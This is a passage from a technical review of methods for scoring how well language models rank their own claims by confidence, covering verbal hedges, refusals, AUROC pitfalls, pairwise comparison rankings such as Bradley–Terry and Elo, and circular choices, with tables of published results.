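The last method ranks phrases by how often the claims that use them are true, so nobody has to judge how confident each phrase sounds. The evaluator calculates this accuracy from a separate set of claims by the same model, already marked true or false. Wang and Zhang list several methods that learn a score for each phrase from a small set of marked examples.

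The result measures something different from a score based on human ratings. Suppose a model says "I'm certain" mostly when it is wrong and "possibly" mostly when it is right. Ranking its phrases by their ordinary meaning would give an AUROC below 0.5, but ranking them by observed accuracy would give one above 0.5, because the evaluator would put "possibly" on top. The higher score shows how much someone could learn from the phrases if they already knew how often the model is right when it uses each one. An ordinary reader doesn't know this and would be misled.

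Chance can also put rare phrases in the wrong order. If claims with one phrase are right 80% of the time and claims with another 70%, and the separate set contains ten examples of each, the less reliable phrase will score higher about 22% of the time.

The separate claims must not include the test claims. Ranking phrases by their accuracy on the test claims gives the highest AUROC that any ordering of those phrases could achieve on those claims, so this method finds a pattern even when there is none. Suppose a model makes ten claims, six true and four false, and uses five phrases twice each at random. The phrases contain no information about which claims are true, so a fair method should give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. There are 945 ways to divide the ten claims into five pairs, and they fall into three groups.

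| Pairs with the same phrase that are both false | Ways | AUROC if fitted on the test claims |
|---|---|---|
| none | 360 | 0.67 |
| one | 540 | 0.92 |
| two | 45 | 1.00 |

The average, calculated for this report, is 0.83. Learning the order of phrases from the test claims inflates the score more in free text, because many hedges occur only once. If every claim had its own phrase, the score would always be a perfect 1. Evaluators with little data can split it in half, learn the order from each half and test it on the other.

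### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning across subjects

An order learned from one subject may not suit another. Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The judges found similar average confidence in the answers to all three sets, between 78% and 84%, but accuracy was 72% on MMLU, 56% on SQuAD 2.0 and 49% on TruthfulQA.

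These averages cover whole answers and do not show which phrases changed. But they suggest that a test set with mixed subjects can make a model's ranking look worse than it is within each subject. Claims marked "possibly" in an easy subject may be correct more often than claims marked "probably" in a hard one, and AUROC compares claims across subjects as well as within them. Reporting a separate AUROC for each subject shows whether this has happened.

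### Answers without a hedge

Most readers take an answer without a hedge as confident, but it is less clear whether it should rank above, below or level with "I'm certain". In the example from Tao and colleagues, people rated the unhedged sentence 78 on average, compared with 90 for "I'm positive". Yeh and colleagues told their judges to rate both kinds of sentence near 100, which would make them roughly equal.

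Whether unhedged answers rank above or below answers containing "I'm certain" can affect many pairs, because unhedged answers are often the largest group. An evaluator with no evidence for either order can calculate the score both ways. If a model almost never uses "I'm certain", the two scores will barely differ.

### Refusals

A refusal such as "I don't know" makes no claim, so it cannot be true or false. Tao and colleagues still include refusals when they calculate AUROC and give them a confidence of 0, which ranks them below every answer the model gave. If the evaluator also counts refusals as not correct, each refusal forms a correctly ordered pair with every correct answer.

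This can produce a high score even when the model gives no useful hedges. Suppose a model receives 20 questions, declines ten, and answers the other ten without hedging, getting six right and four wrong.

| | Mixed pairs | Correctly ordered | Tied | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals left out | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0.50 |
| Refusals ranked last and counted as incorrect | 84 | 60 | 24 | 0.86 |

Each figure is correct for a different purpose. The 0.86 includes credit for recognizing questions the model should not answer, a useful ability and the reason Tao and colleagues include refusals. The 0.50 shows that the wording does not help someone decide which of the ten claims to check. It is better to leave refusals out when ranking claims and report how many there were. That number is essential because a model that declines all its doubtful questions leaves few false claims to rank, and its AUROC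 can fall even though it has become safer to use.

Some apparent refusals are actually claims. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions that the accompanying passage does not answer, so "the passage doesn't say" can be true, and a model can be confident of it. This may be why Yeh and colleagues told their judges to rate a firm statement that information is missing near 100. In the same prompt, they told the judges to rate abstentions near 0, so the instructions conflict for a firm "there isn't enough information to answer".

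Another widely used prompt, which Gal Yona and colleagues wrote in 2024 for a different purpose, assigns a score of 1.0 when the model avoids the question. An evaluator who reused those scores unchanged for AUROC would rank refusals as high as the most confident claims.

### Phrases with no clear order

Some pairs of phrases have no obvious order, such as "I think", which describes the speaker's opinion, and "possibly", which means that something could be true. People may reasonably disagree about which expresses more confidence, or decline to rank them. Language models are also inconsistent about such phrases. In a list of sentences that Tao and colleagues reproduce, a model put "It's possible he was 20" at the "low" level of confidence and "Possibly, his age was 20" one level lower.

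Being unable to rank two phrases, such as "I think" and "possibly", is different from judging them equal. If they expressed the same confidence, anything slightly stronger than "I think" would rank above "possibly". Yet someone who cannot rank "I think" against "possibly" usually cannot rank the slightly stronger "I do think" against it either. Treating every unclear case as a tie can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose "probably" clearly ranks above "possibly", but "I think" has no clear order with either. If "I think" were equal to both, "probably" and "possibly" would be equal to each other.

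The Fitelson–McCarthy penalty assigns a value to ties but none to missing comparisons, so it does not cover this situation. The following example illustrates an evaluator's three options. Suppose Model A had written "I think" instead of "likely" and "possibly" instead of "unsure". Of its 24 mixed pairs, 19 would be unaffected. Each of the other five would contain one claim with "I think" and one with "possibly". The true claim would have "I think" in four of these pairs and "possibly" in one.

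| Treatment of the five pairs | Correctly ordered | Misordered | Tied | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think" ranks higher | 13 | 4 | 7 | 0.69 |
| "Possibly" ranks higher | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0.56 |
| Counted as ties | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0.63 |
| Left out | 9 | 3 | 7 | 0.66 |

Counting the pairs as ties gives the average of the scores under the two possible orders. This is a sensible single figure because a reader who cannot order the phrases and picks an order at random would get the same score on average. The evaluator should describe this tie scoring as a convention, not as evidence that the model was equally confident in both claims.

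Leaving the pairs out changes the score's denominator from 24 to 19. This option has the same weakness as gamma, because a model can improve its score by using vague phrases for claims it would otherwise misorder. Anyone who chooses it should report the share of pairs that remain.

Reporting the lowest and highest scores, here 0.56 and 0.69, shows how much the result depends on the order of the phrases. It can also show that a comparison between models is undecided. Model B's AUROC of 0.625 falls in the middle of this range, so whether Model A ranks its claims better depends on whether "I think" or "possibly" is read as more confident. Counting the pairs as ties would make the two models look equal. If Model B had scored 0.50, Model A would have been better with either order.

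With more phrases, the evaluator has to score complete orders. If "probably" ranks above "possibly" and "I think" could go anywhere, there are three orders to check, with "I think" first, second or last. Picking the most favorable result for each pair separately could put "I think" above "probably" but below "possibly", which contradicts the ranking of "probably" above "possibly". The highest score in the range comes from choosing the order after seeing the answer key, so reporting it alone would be another way of fitting the phrases on the test claims.

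### How well models rank claims in words

Unless they are asked to hedge, most models in recent tests barely rank their claims through their wording. Tao and colleagues gave ten models SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, and asked for one-sentence answers. They then repeated the test, telling the models to hedge precisely if uncertain. For comparison, they asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and, for eight of the models, measured how closely repeated answers to the same question agreed in meaning. The table shows AUROC for each method, with refusals included.

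| Model | Words, no instruction | Words, asked to hedge | Number | Agreement of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
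| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Asking for hedges helped every model and raised the average from 0.56 to 0.68. Asking for numbers gave an average of 0.67, so words did about as well overall, but individual models differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked its answers well in words and no better than chance in numbers, while GPT-5 did the opposite. Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-5's hedges improved substantially when it could reason longer before answering.

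Refusals may explain part of the good results on SimpleQA. Without any instruction to hedge, GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.76 on SimpleQA, but only 0.54 on NQ-Open and 0.57 on PopQA, two other sets of factual questions. It answered about 20% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with nearly 60% of those in NQ-Open, so there were more questions for it to decline on SimpleQA. Tao and colleagues don't report an AUROC without refusals, so we can't tell how much refusals contributed.

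Tao and colleagues report results on the two other sets for three of the models. Numbers also ranked answers better than words did in five of these six cases, even when the researchers had asked the models to hedge. The largest gap was for GPT-5-mini on NQ-Open, where words scored 0.60 and numbers scored 0.74. The exception was Qwen3-235B on PopQA, where words scored 0.71 and numbers scored 0.66.

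Wang and Zhang found a smaller but fairly consistent disadvantage for words. They tested two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (questions in a conversation). The first row below gives the average AUROC when each model answered once, and the second when Wang and Zhang combined five answers.

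| | Words | One number | Numbers for two candidate answers | Numbers for several answers, adding up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Five answers combined | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With one answer, ranking by words beat ranking by a single number in only 3 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, all with Qwen3. GPT-5-mini's AUROC for words ranged from 0.58 on CoQA to 0.79 on HotpotQA, so a result on one question set is a poor predictor of the result on another. Combining five answers instead of using one improved word-based rankings more than switching from words to numbers did.

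Wang and Zhang suggest that phrases did poorly because they are hard to convert reliably into numbers. For a single answer, this explains poor calibration better than it explains a low AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers. The conversion can lower AUROC only if it puts some phrases in the wrong order or gives different phrases the same number. Otherwise, the phrases themselves must have contained less information.

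Words are most clearly worse than numbers in machine translation. Marashian and colleagues asked two models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, to rate their confidence that each word of a translation was correct, with either a number from 0 to 1 or one of the six labels. The translations were from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and people had marked the errors. Numbers had a higher AUROC than labels for both models in all five languages.

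| | Number | Label | Model's internal probability for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Numbers allow finer distinctions than labels, but both models gave only multiples of 0.1. Aya 23 ranked words better with numbers even though 97% of its numbers were multiples of 0.2, so it used little more than six levels, the same number as the labels allowed. The prompts may be part of the reason. The prompt for numbers included an instruction to look for subtle shifts in meaning, tone and style, whereas the prompt for labels described errors more briefly, so the two tests differed in more than the form of the answer. The labels were better calibrated, and with a single cut-off Llama 3 70B found errors slightly better with them than with numbers. For Aya 23, labels were the worst of the tested methods at finding errors.

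Signals that do not depend on the model's own report of its confidence usually rank claims better than its words do. In the SimpleQA table, agreement between repeated answers ranked claims better than requested hedges did for five of the eight models. Yeh and colleagues found the same for their five open models when the models were not asked to hedge.

| | Words | Internal probability of the answer | Agreement of repeated answers |
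|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The comparison on MMLU puts word-based ranking at a disadvantage, because the prompt asked for only the letter of the answer and left no room for a hedge. On TruthfulQA, words did about as well as the other signals. Instructing these models to hedge raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05, a smaller gain than Tao and colleagues found with the models they tested.

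### Teaching models to choose better words

Other signals often contain more information than a model's words, so developers can try to train the model to put that information into words. Tao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model. For each of 200 questions from SimpleQA, they measured how much ten of the model's answers agreed, then trained it to answer in sentences that expressed a matching level of confidence. Without any instruction to hedge, its AUROC on other SimpleQA questions rose from 0.48 to 0.58, still below the 0.66 achieved with the instruction and no training. On NQ-Open it rose from 0.50 to 0.73, slightly better than all other methods, including agreement between repeated answers (0.725).

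Yeh and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and rewrote its answers. Their system takes a confidence signal, adjusts it to match accuracy on a set of marked examples, finds phrases with a similar rating in its dictionary, and has another model insert them. The results depend on the confidence signal.

| | Original wording | Rewritten using the original wording as the signal | Rewritten using agreement of repeated answers |
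|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The middle column shows almost no change, although the same rewriting greatly improved calibration. This is expected because an adjustment that keeps the order of the original phrases cannot improve the ranking. The gains in the last column come from information missing from the original words.

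## Asking a model which of two claims it is surer of

An evaluator can ask a model to compare its claims directly instead of interpreting the phrases it uses to express confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues proposed this because models that rate claims one at a time tend to repeat a few numbers. GPT-4, for example, gave 0.9 for half of its answers. If those answers included half of the true claims and half of the false ones, a quarter of all pairs of one true and one false claim would be tied at 0.9.

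More recent models also give the same few confidence levels repeatedly. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) counted the distinct levels that models used on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Claude Haiku used eight, Gemini Flash two and GPT-5-nano only one, which ties every pair and gives an AUROC of 0.5. A model that uses few levels can still rank its answers well, as the stronger models in the study did.

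### From choices to a ranking

The method has three steps:

1. The model answers each multiple-choice question once.
2. For each question, the evaluator draws up to 15 others at random. Each time, the model sees both questions with its own answers and must name the one it is more confident of having answered correctly.
3. A program turns all these choices into one score per answer and sorts the answers by score.

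The third step is necessary because the choices don't form a ranking by themselves. A set of 250 questions has 31,125 pairs, and 15 comparisons per question cover at most 12% of them. Some choices also contradict each other. Shrivastava and colleagues tried three programs for ranking players of competitive games, treating each answer as a player and each choice as a win.

The Bradley–Terry model gives every claim a positive number called its strength. If A has strength *s* and B has strength *t*, the language model should choose A over B with probability *s* / (*s* + *t*). The program looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

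Suppose a language model compares claims A and B four times and chooses A three times. It also compares B and C four times and chooses B three times, but never compares A with C. Strengths of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit these choices exactly, since 9 / (9 + 3) and 3 / (3 + 1) are both 75%. The ranking is therefore A, B, C. The strengths also predict that the model would choose A over C 90% of the time (9 / (9 + 1)). Only the ratios matter, so 90, 30 and 10 would fit equally well.

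If the model had chosen A over B all four times, raising A's strength would always improve the fit, so there would be no best value. Shrivastava and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty for extreme strengths.

Elo, the rating system used in chess, starts all claims at the same score and goes through the choices one at a time. After each choice it moves points from the losing claim to the winning one, and moves more if the result was unexpected. The final scores depend on the order of the choices, whereas Bradley–Terry uses all the choices at once, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. TrueSkill extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each score is.

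Counting each claim's wins can be enough. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), an earlier study found that win counts and Bradley–Terry performed almost identically when judges had compared every pair. Bradley–Terry was slightly but consistently better when they had compared only some pairs, presumably because it accounts for which other claims each claim was compared with.

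If the evaluator asks about only some pairs, a chain of comparisons must connect every claim to every other. Otherwise the claims fall into separate groups that can't be ranked against each other. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had a language model judge which of two texts sounded more certain. It paired each text with enough random others to make such chains very likely, then added comparisons between texts that were close in the first ranking, where the order was most doubtful. An evaluator who can make only a limited number of comparisons could do the same with a model's claims.

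### Results for five models

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice sets covering science, social science and everyday reasoning. They compared the method with asking for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and with repeated sampling, which asked for both 15 times and combined the results.

Their main measure was the area under the selective accuracy curve. The table gives this area, averaged over the 14 sets, with AUROC in brackets. For comparisons, each figure is the best result from the three ranking programs.

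| Model | One number | Repeated sampling | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 (0.575) | 0.774 (0.774) | 0.823 (0.856) |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 (0.642) | 0.813 (0.730) | 0.823 (0.719) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 (0.627) | 0.811 (0.700) | 0.819 (0.713) |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 (0.698) | 0.854 (0.774) | 0.872 (0.763) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 (0.685) | 0.865 (0.726) | 0.864 (0.713) |

On average, comparisons raised the area by 3.5 percentage points over asking for one number and by 1.7 points over repeated sampling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing over repeated sampling. These averages slightly overstate the gains because they use the best program for each model, chosen after seeing the results. With TrueSkill for every model, the average gains would have been 3.5 and 1.6 points.

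The advantage of comparisons over asking for one number is convincing, because both methods rank the same answers and all five models improved on both measures. Their advantage over repeated sampling is much less certain. By AUROC, comparisons beat sampling for only two of the five models, Llama and Gemini, and without Llama their average is about half a point lower than sampling's. The two measures may disagree because repeated sampling also combines its 15 answers into a final one, which may differ from the answer the other methods rank. The other measure depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so some of the difference may come from the answers themselves.

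Results also varied by subject. On college chemistry, Llama's area was 0.75 with comparisons, 0.59 with one number and 0.49 with repeated sampling. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, repeated sampling did best at 0.92, while comparisons scored 0.87.

Shrivastava and colleagues then varied the method in three ways.

With Llama, the advantage of comparisons over the same number of repeated samples grew from 2.2 points at 5 comparisons per question to 3.2 at 10 and 4.9 at 15. With GPT-4o, it grew from 0.9 points at 5 to 1.8 at 10 and then stopped growing, so extra comparisons don't always help.

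Asking GPT-4o to explain each choice lowered its area from 87.2% to 86.8%. The explanations sometimes included invented evidence that made the model confident in both answers.

When GPT-4o saw only the two questions, without its answers, and had to say which was more difficult, its area fell to 81.9%, still close to the 84.0% it achieved by rating each answer with a single number. Seeing its own answers probably helps the model, but part of the drop may come from asking about difficulty instead of confidence, since a question can be hard for most people yet easy for GPT-4o.

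Comparisons can also help when the evaluator wants to measure how difficult questions are. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* cites a 2024 test by Vatsal Raina and Mark Gales on 658 reading-comprehension questions. ChatGPT-3.5's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the questions' difficulty, versus 0.18 when it rated each question separately.

### Evidence from newer models

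Newer models have replaced all five that Shrivastava and colleagues tested. No one appears to have published a repeat of their experiment with models from 2026, though a few later studies used related methods.

*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) compared four ways of getting confidence estimates from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Offering the model a statement and its negation side by side worked better overall than asking for a number from 0 to 10. However, a statement and its negation concern the same fact, so choosing between them is easier than comparing confidence in two unrelated claims.

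*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result. Models proposed matches in a Reddit data set, and the researchers ranked the matches in two ways, by a confidence score and by 15 rounds of comparisons. With the cutoff set so that 90% of accepted matches were correct, the scores recovered 8.7% of the true matches and the comparisons 3.6%. But the scores came from GPT-5.2 with extensive reasoning and the comparisons from the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the difference may be due to the models.

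Neither study shows whether comparisons would still work better than numbers with a strong current model. If such a model spreads its numbers more widely than GPT-4 did, comparisons would have fewer ties to break and would probably help less.

### Scoring the choices themselves

An evaluator who only wants to know how well a model compares its claims can score its choices directly, without building a ranking. Only pairs with one true and one false claim count, and a choice is right if the model picks the true one. The prompt forces a choice, so there are no ties, and the penalty is 0 for a right choice and 2 for a wrong one. The average penalty is therefore twice the share of wrong choices.

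If the evaluator asks about every pair of one true and one false claim, and the choices all agree with one ranking, the share of right choices equals that ranking's AUROC. The share can still be calculated when no single ranking agrees with all the choices.

Random pairing wastes many comparisons if the model is usually right. If 225 of 250 answers are true, only 18% of pairs contain one true and one false answer, so only about 680 of 3,750 random comparisons count. An evaluator who already has the answer key can ask about these mixed pairs only, as long as the prompt doesn't reveal that one of the two answers is false.

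Shrivastava and colleagues reported scores only for the finished rankings. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, reported the share of right choices, which they call AUCa. Their prompt showed the model two questions and asked which one it was more confident of answering correctly. The model chose first and then answered both questions. Steyvers and colleagues note that researchers use similar forced choices with people to reduce the response bias that distorts gamma.

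The next table compares GPT-4.1-mini's choices with the numbers it gave when it rated its answers one at a time, before any additional training.

| Question set | Right choices | AUROC of its numbers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (college-level exams) | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.47 | 0.67 |
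| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The choices did better on four of the six sets, but the comparison is not quite fair. Steyvers and colleagues used only pairs of questions where the model's repeated answers were more consistent on one than on the other. This probably left out some of the hardest pairs, while the AUROC for numbers has no such filter.

### Asking in both orders

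A model may favour a question because it comes first or second, rather than because the model is more confident about it. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes this position bias as a known problem when language models compare texts. If a model picks A with 70% probability when A comes first, it should pick B with 30% probability when B comes first, but the two probabilities often don't add up to 100%.

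In tests by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini chose the first question 55% of the time, which they regard as a minor tendency. They randomized the order but didn't ask about each pair both ways, so the figure doesn't show how many choices depended on position. We can still estimate a minimum by supposing that the model would also pick the first question 55% of the time if it saw every pair in both orders. A pair with a stable choice adds one first-place pick and one second-place pick, so pairs where the model picked the first question both times would have to outnumber those where it picked the second both times by 10% of all pairs. The choice would therefore change with the order in at least 10% of pairs. The true share could be much higher, because each pair where the model picked the second question both times would offset one where it picked the first both times.

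Asking in both orders and averaging the two penalties corrects for a model's preference for one position. A mixed pair gets 0 if the model picks the true claim both times, 2 if it picks the false claim both times, and 1 if its choice changes. A tie also gets 1, so this penalty is reasonable for a model that has shown no stable preference. A model that always picks the first claim gets 1 on every mixed pair, the same as a model that ties everything. It would get a perfect score if the evaluator asked in only one order and always listed the true claim first.

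Suppose a model sees 100 mixed pairs in both orders. It is right both times on 60 pairs, wrong both times on 15, and changes its choice on 25. Its share of right choices is 145 out of 200, or 72.5%. Counting only the 75 stable pairs would raise this to 80%, but that score would have the same weakness as gamma, because inconsistent choices on difficult pairs would not lower it. Reporting the 72.5% together with the 25% of pairs on which the model changed its choice is more informative.

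The evaluator can treat these pairs as ties in a ranking program too. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which ranks models by the quality of their answers, counts a tie as half a win for each side in a Bradley–Terry calculation, as is common.

### Circular choices

A model can make the same choice whichever claim in a pair comes first and still form a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A cycle gets exactly the same penalty as a three-way tie, even though no set of facts could make all three choices right unless the claims were all true or all false.

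When three claims are neither all true nor all false, one of them differs in truth value from the other two. That claim belongs to both of the mixed pairs. In a cycle, every claim wins one comparison and loses one, so one of the mixed pairs is correctly ordered and the other is misordered. The total penalty is 0 + 2 = 2. In a three-way tie, both mixed pairs are tied, and the total is 1 + 1 = 2. (This proof follows from the definitions of the penalties and does not come from a published source.)

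| | Only A true | Only B true | Only C true | Only A false | Only B false | Only C false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Three-way tie | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cycle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The share of right choices doesn't reveal cycles either. A model that gets half of its mixed pairs right may have made cyclic choices, or it may have ranked the claims consistently but no better than chance.

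An evaluator therefore has to count cycles separately. If the model has compared every pair in a group of claims, the evaluator can do this from each claim's number of wins, without inspecting every set of three. In a set without a cycle, exactly one claim beats both of the others. A claim with *w* wins beats both others in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 sets, so adding up this number for all the claims gives the number of sets without a cycle. For example, five claims with 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins form ten sets of three. Of these, 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 have no cycle, so two do. A model that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets on average, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are circular.

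Random pairing is a poor way to find cycles. If the model compares 12% of the pairs, it compares all three pairs in fewer than 0.2% of the sets of three claims. This may be why Shrivastava and colleagues mention occasional circular choices without giving a rate. Picking 30 claims at random and asking about all 435 pairs would be better, because it gives 4,060 complete sets of three. The pairs should include those where both claims are true or both are false, because every set of three contains at least one such pair.

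*Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) describes a model that compared possible answers to a trivia question about which snooker player was known as "The Grinder". The model picked the more likely answer in each pair, and many of its choices conflicted. Because this example concerns rival answers to a single question, it doesn't establish how common cycles are when a model compares its answers to different questions.

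### What is wrong with a cycle

Fitelson and McCarthy's ban on dominated rankings does not rule out a cycle among three unrelated claims, where a model is surer of A than B, of B than C, and of C than A. The cycle has the same penalty as a three-way tie in every possible world, and no ranking dominates the tie, because the tie agrees with giving all three claims the same probability. An argument against cycles therefore needs a basis other than this measure of accuracy.

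The traditional objection to a cyclic confidence ranking is that it can lose a person money. Suppose someone is more confident in claim A than in B, in B than in C, and in C than in A. She holds a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Since she is more confident in C, she pays a cent to exchange it for a ticket that pays $1 if C is true. She then pays a cent to exchange that for a similar ticket for B, and another cent to exchange B for A. She now has her original ticket and three cents less. *Money-Pump Arguments* explains that in a money pump like this one, the person ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face.

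Icard (2016), in *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, extends this reasoning to every set of comparisons that no probability function agrees with, including some that contain no cycle. He proves that a person's preferred acts can systematically leave her worse off whatever happens if and only if her comparisons are of this kind.

The earlier five-horse race shows how this can happen without a cycle. Suppose the person makes the three comparisons given there and is also more confident that horse 1, 3 or 4 will win than that horse 2 or 5 will. For each of the four comparisons, she would pay a cent to swap a $1 ticket on the result she thinks less likely for one on the result she thinks more likely. After four swaps, she has spent four cents on tickets that pay the same as her old ones whichever horse wins. If horse 3 wins, for instance, two of the old tickets would have paid,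 and two of the new ones do.

Someone who acts on a language model's comparisons one at a time can lose money if the comparisons form a cycle, although the model itself loses none in a test. If a company pays to move its limited checking time to another claim whenever the model ranks that claim as less certain, a cycle can bring it back to the claim it started with, after it has paid for every move.

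### What a finished ranking hides

A ranking program always produces an order, even when the choices don't support one. If the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A once each, Bradley–Terry gives the three claims equal strength. Elo breaks the tie by accident. With a starting score of 1,000, one pass through the choices, and the default settings of Shrivastava and colleagues, it calculates as follows:

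| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After A beats B | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| After B beats C | 1,200 | 1,104 | 696 |
| After C beats A | 821 | 1,104 | 1,075 |

The final order is B, C, A. If the program had started with B's win over C and ended with A's win over B, the order would have been C, A, B. If only B is true, the first ranking has a total penalty of 0 and the second has a total penalty of 4, though the model made the same three choices. Shuffling the choices several times and averaging the results would reduce the effect of their order.

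A ranking can also be much more accurate than the individual comparisons it is built from. Suppose half of a model's claims are true. When one claim in a pair is true and the other false, the model picks the true one 70% of the time; otherwise it chooses at random. A true claim then wins 60% of its comparisons on average, and a false one 40%. If each claim takes part in about 30 comparisons, as it would with 15 random partners per question, and the errors are independent, ranking the claims by their wins gives an AUROC of about 0.94. Someone who saw only the AUROC would greatly overestimate how reliably the model judges a single pair.

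In practice the improvement is likely to be smaller, because errors are not independent. A model that is wrongly sure of a claim will tend to choose it over every opponent, and adding comparisons does not correct that. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) points out that the usual Bradley–Terry calculation assumes comparisons are independent. An evaluator who reports both the share of right choices and the AUROC of the ranking lets readers see how much of the result comes from combining many choices.

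The scores can also look like probabilities, because Shrivastava and colleagues rescale them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. But a score of 0 means only that the claim ranked last. A model that is almost certain of all its claims could make the same choices, and so get the same scores, as a model that doubts them all.

This makes one later use of the method questionable. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) had six models compare every pair of questions about 37 programming languages, rescaled the Elo and TrueSkill scores in the same way, and measured overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from the average score. But overconfidence depends on a model's level of confidence, and comparisons show only the order, such as whether the model is more confident about Python than about COBOL.

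### Training models to compare

If a model used the same information to compare two answers as to rate one, training it on either task should improve both. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They collected ten answers to each training question and measured how consistent the answers were. For comparisons, they trained the model to choose the question with the more consistent answers. For ratings, they trained it to state a number based on how often answers with that level of consistency were correct.

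They trained the models on the exam, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and tested them on the other three sets. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini, with the AUROC of its ratings in the upper half and its share of right choices in the lower half.

| | No training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings:** TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
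| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| **Comparisons:** TruthfulQA | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| LegalBench | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Training on comparisons did not improve ratings on any of the three sets. After training on ratings, the model chose correctly more often in comparisons on medicine and law but less often on TruthfulQA, and Steyvers and colleagues estimate the overall change as zero. They also checked how often the model chose the question with the more consistent answers. This measure can also use pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, so it is less affected by chance. By this measure, training on ratings made comparisons slightly worse.

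Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn rating and comparing as separate routines. The results support this for what the models learned in training, but both routines could still draw on the same information, with each kind of training teaching the model to express it in only one format. Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini better ratings on all three sets than training on ratings alone. Llama's ratings also improved with joint training, but it chose the question with the more consistent answers less often than after training on comparisons alone (66% compared with 69%).

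A model's skill at comparing claims in a test is weak evidence that its percentages will rank its claims well. Developers who want a model to be good at both tasks should therefore train and test it on both. An evaluator should score the kind of report that users will see.

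## What distorts a ranking score and what it cannot show

A model can get a high AUROC without being able to tell true claims from false ones within any one set of questions. Suppose it makes 100 claims on an easy set, 90 of them true, and 100 claims on a hard set, 10 of them true. It labels every claim in the easy set "certain" and every claim in the hard set "unsure". All the claims within a set tie, so AUROC is 0.5 for each set. If an evaluator pools the two sets, AUROC rises to 0.90.

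| Mixed pairs in the pool | Correctly ordered | Misordered | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims from the same set | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| True claim from the easy set, false claim from the hard set | 8,100 | 0 | 0 |
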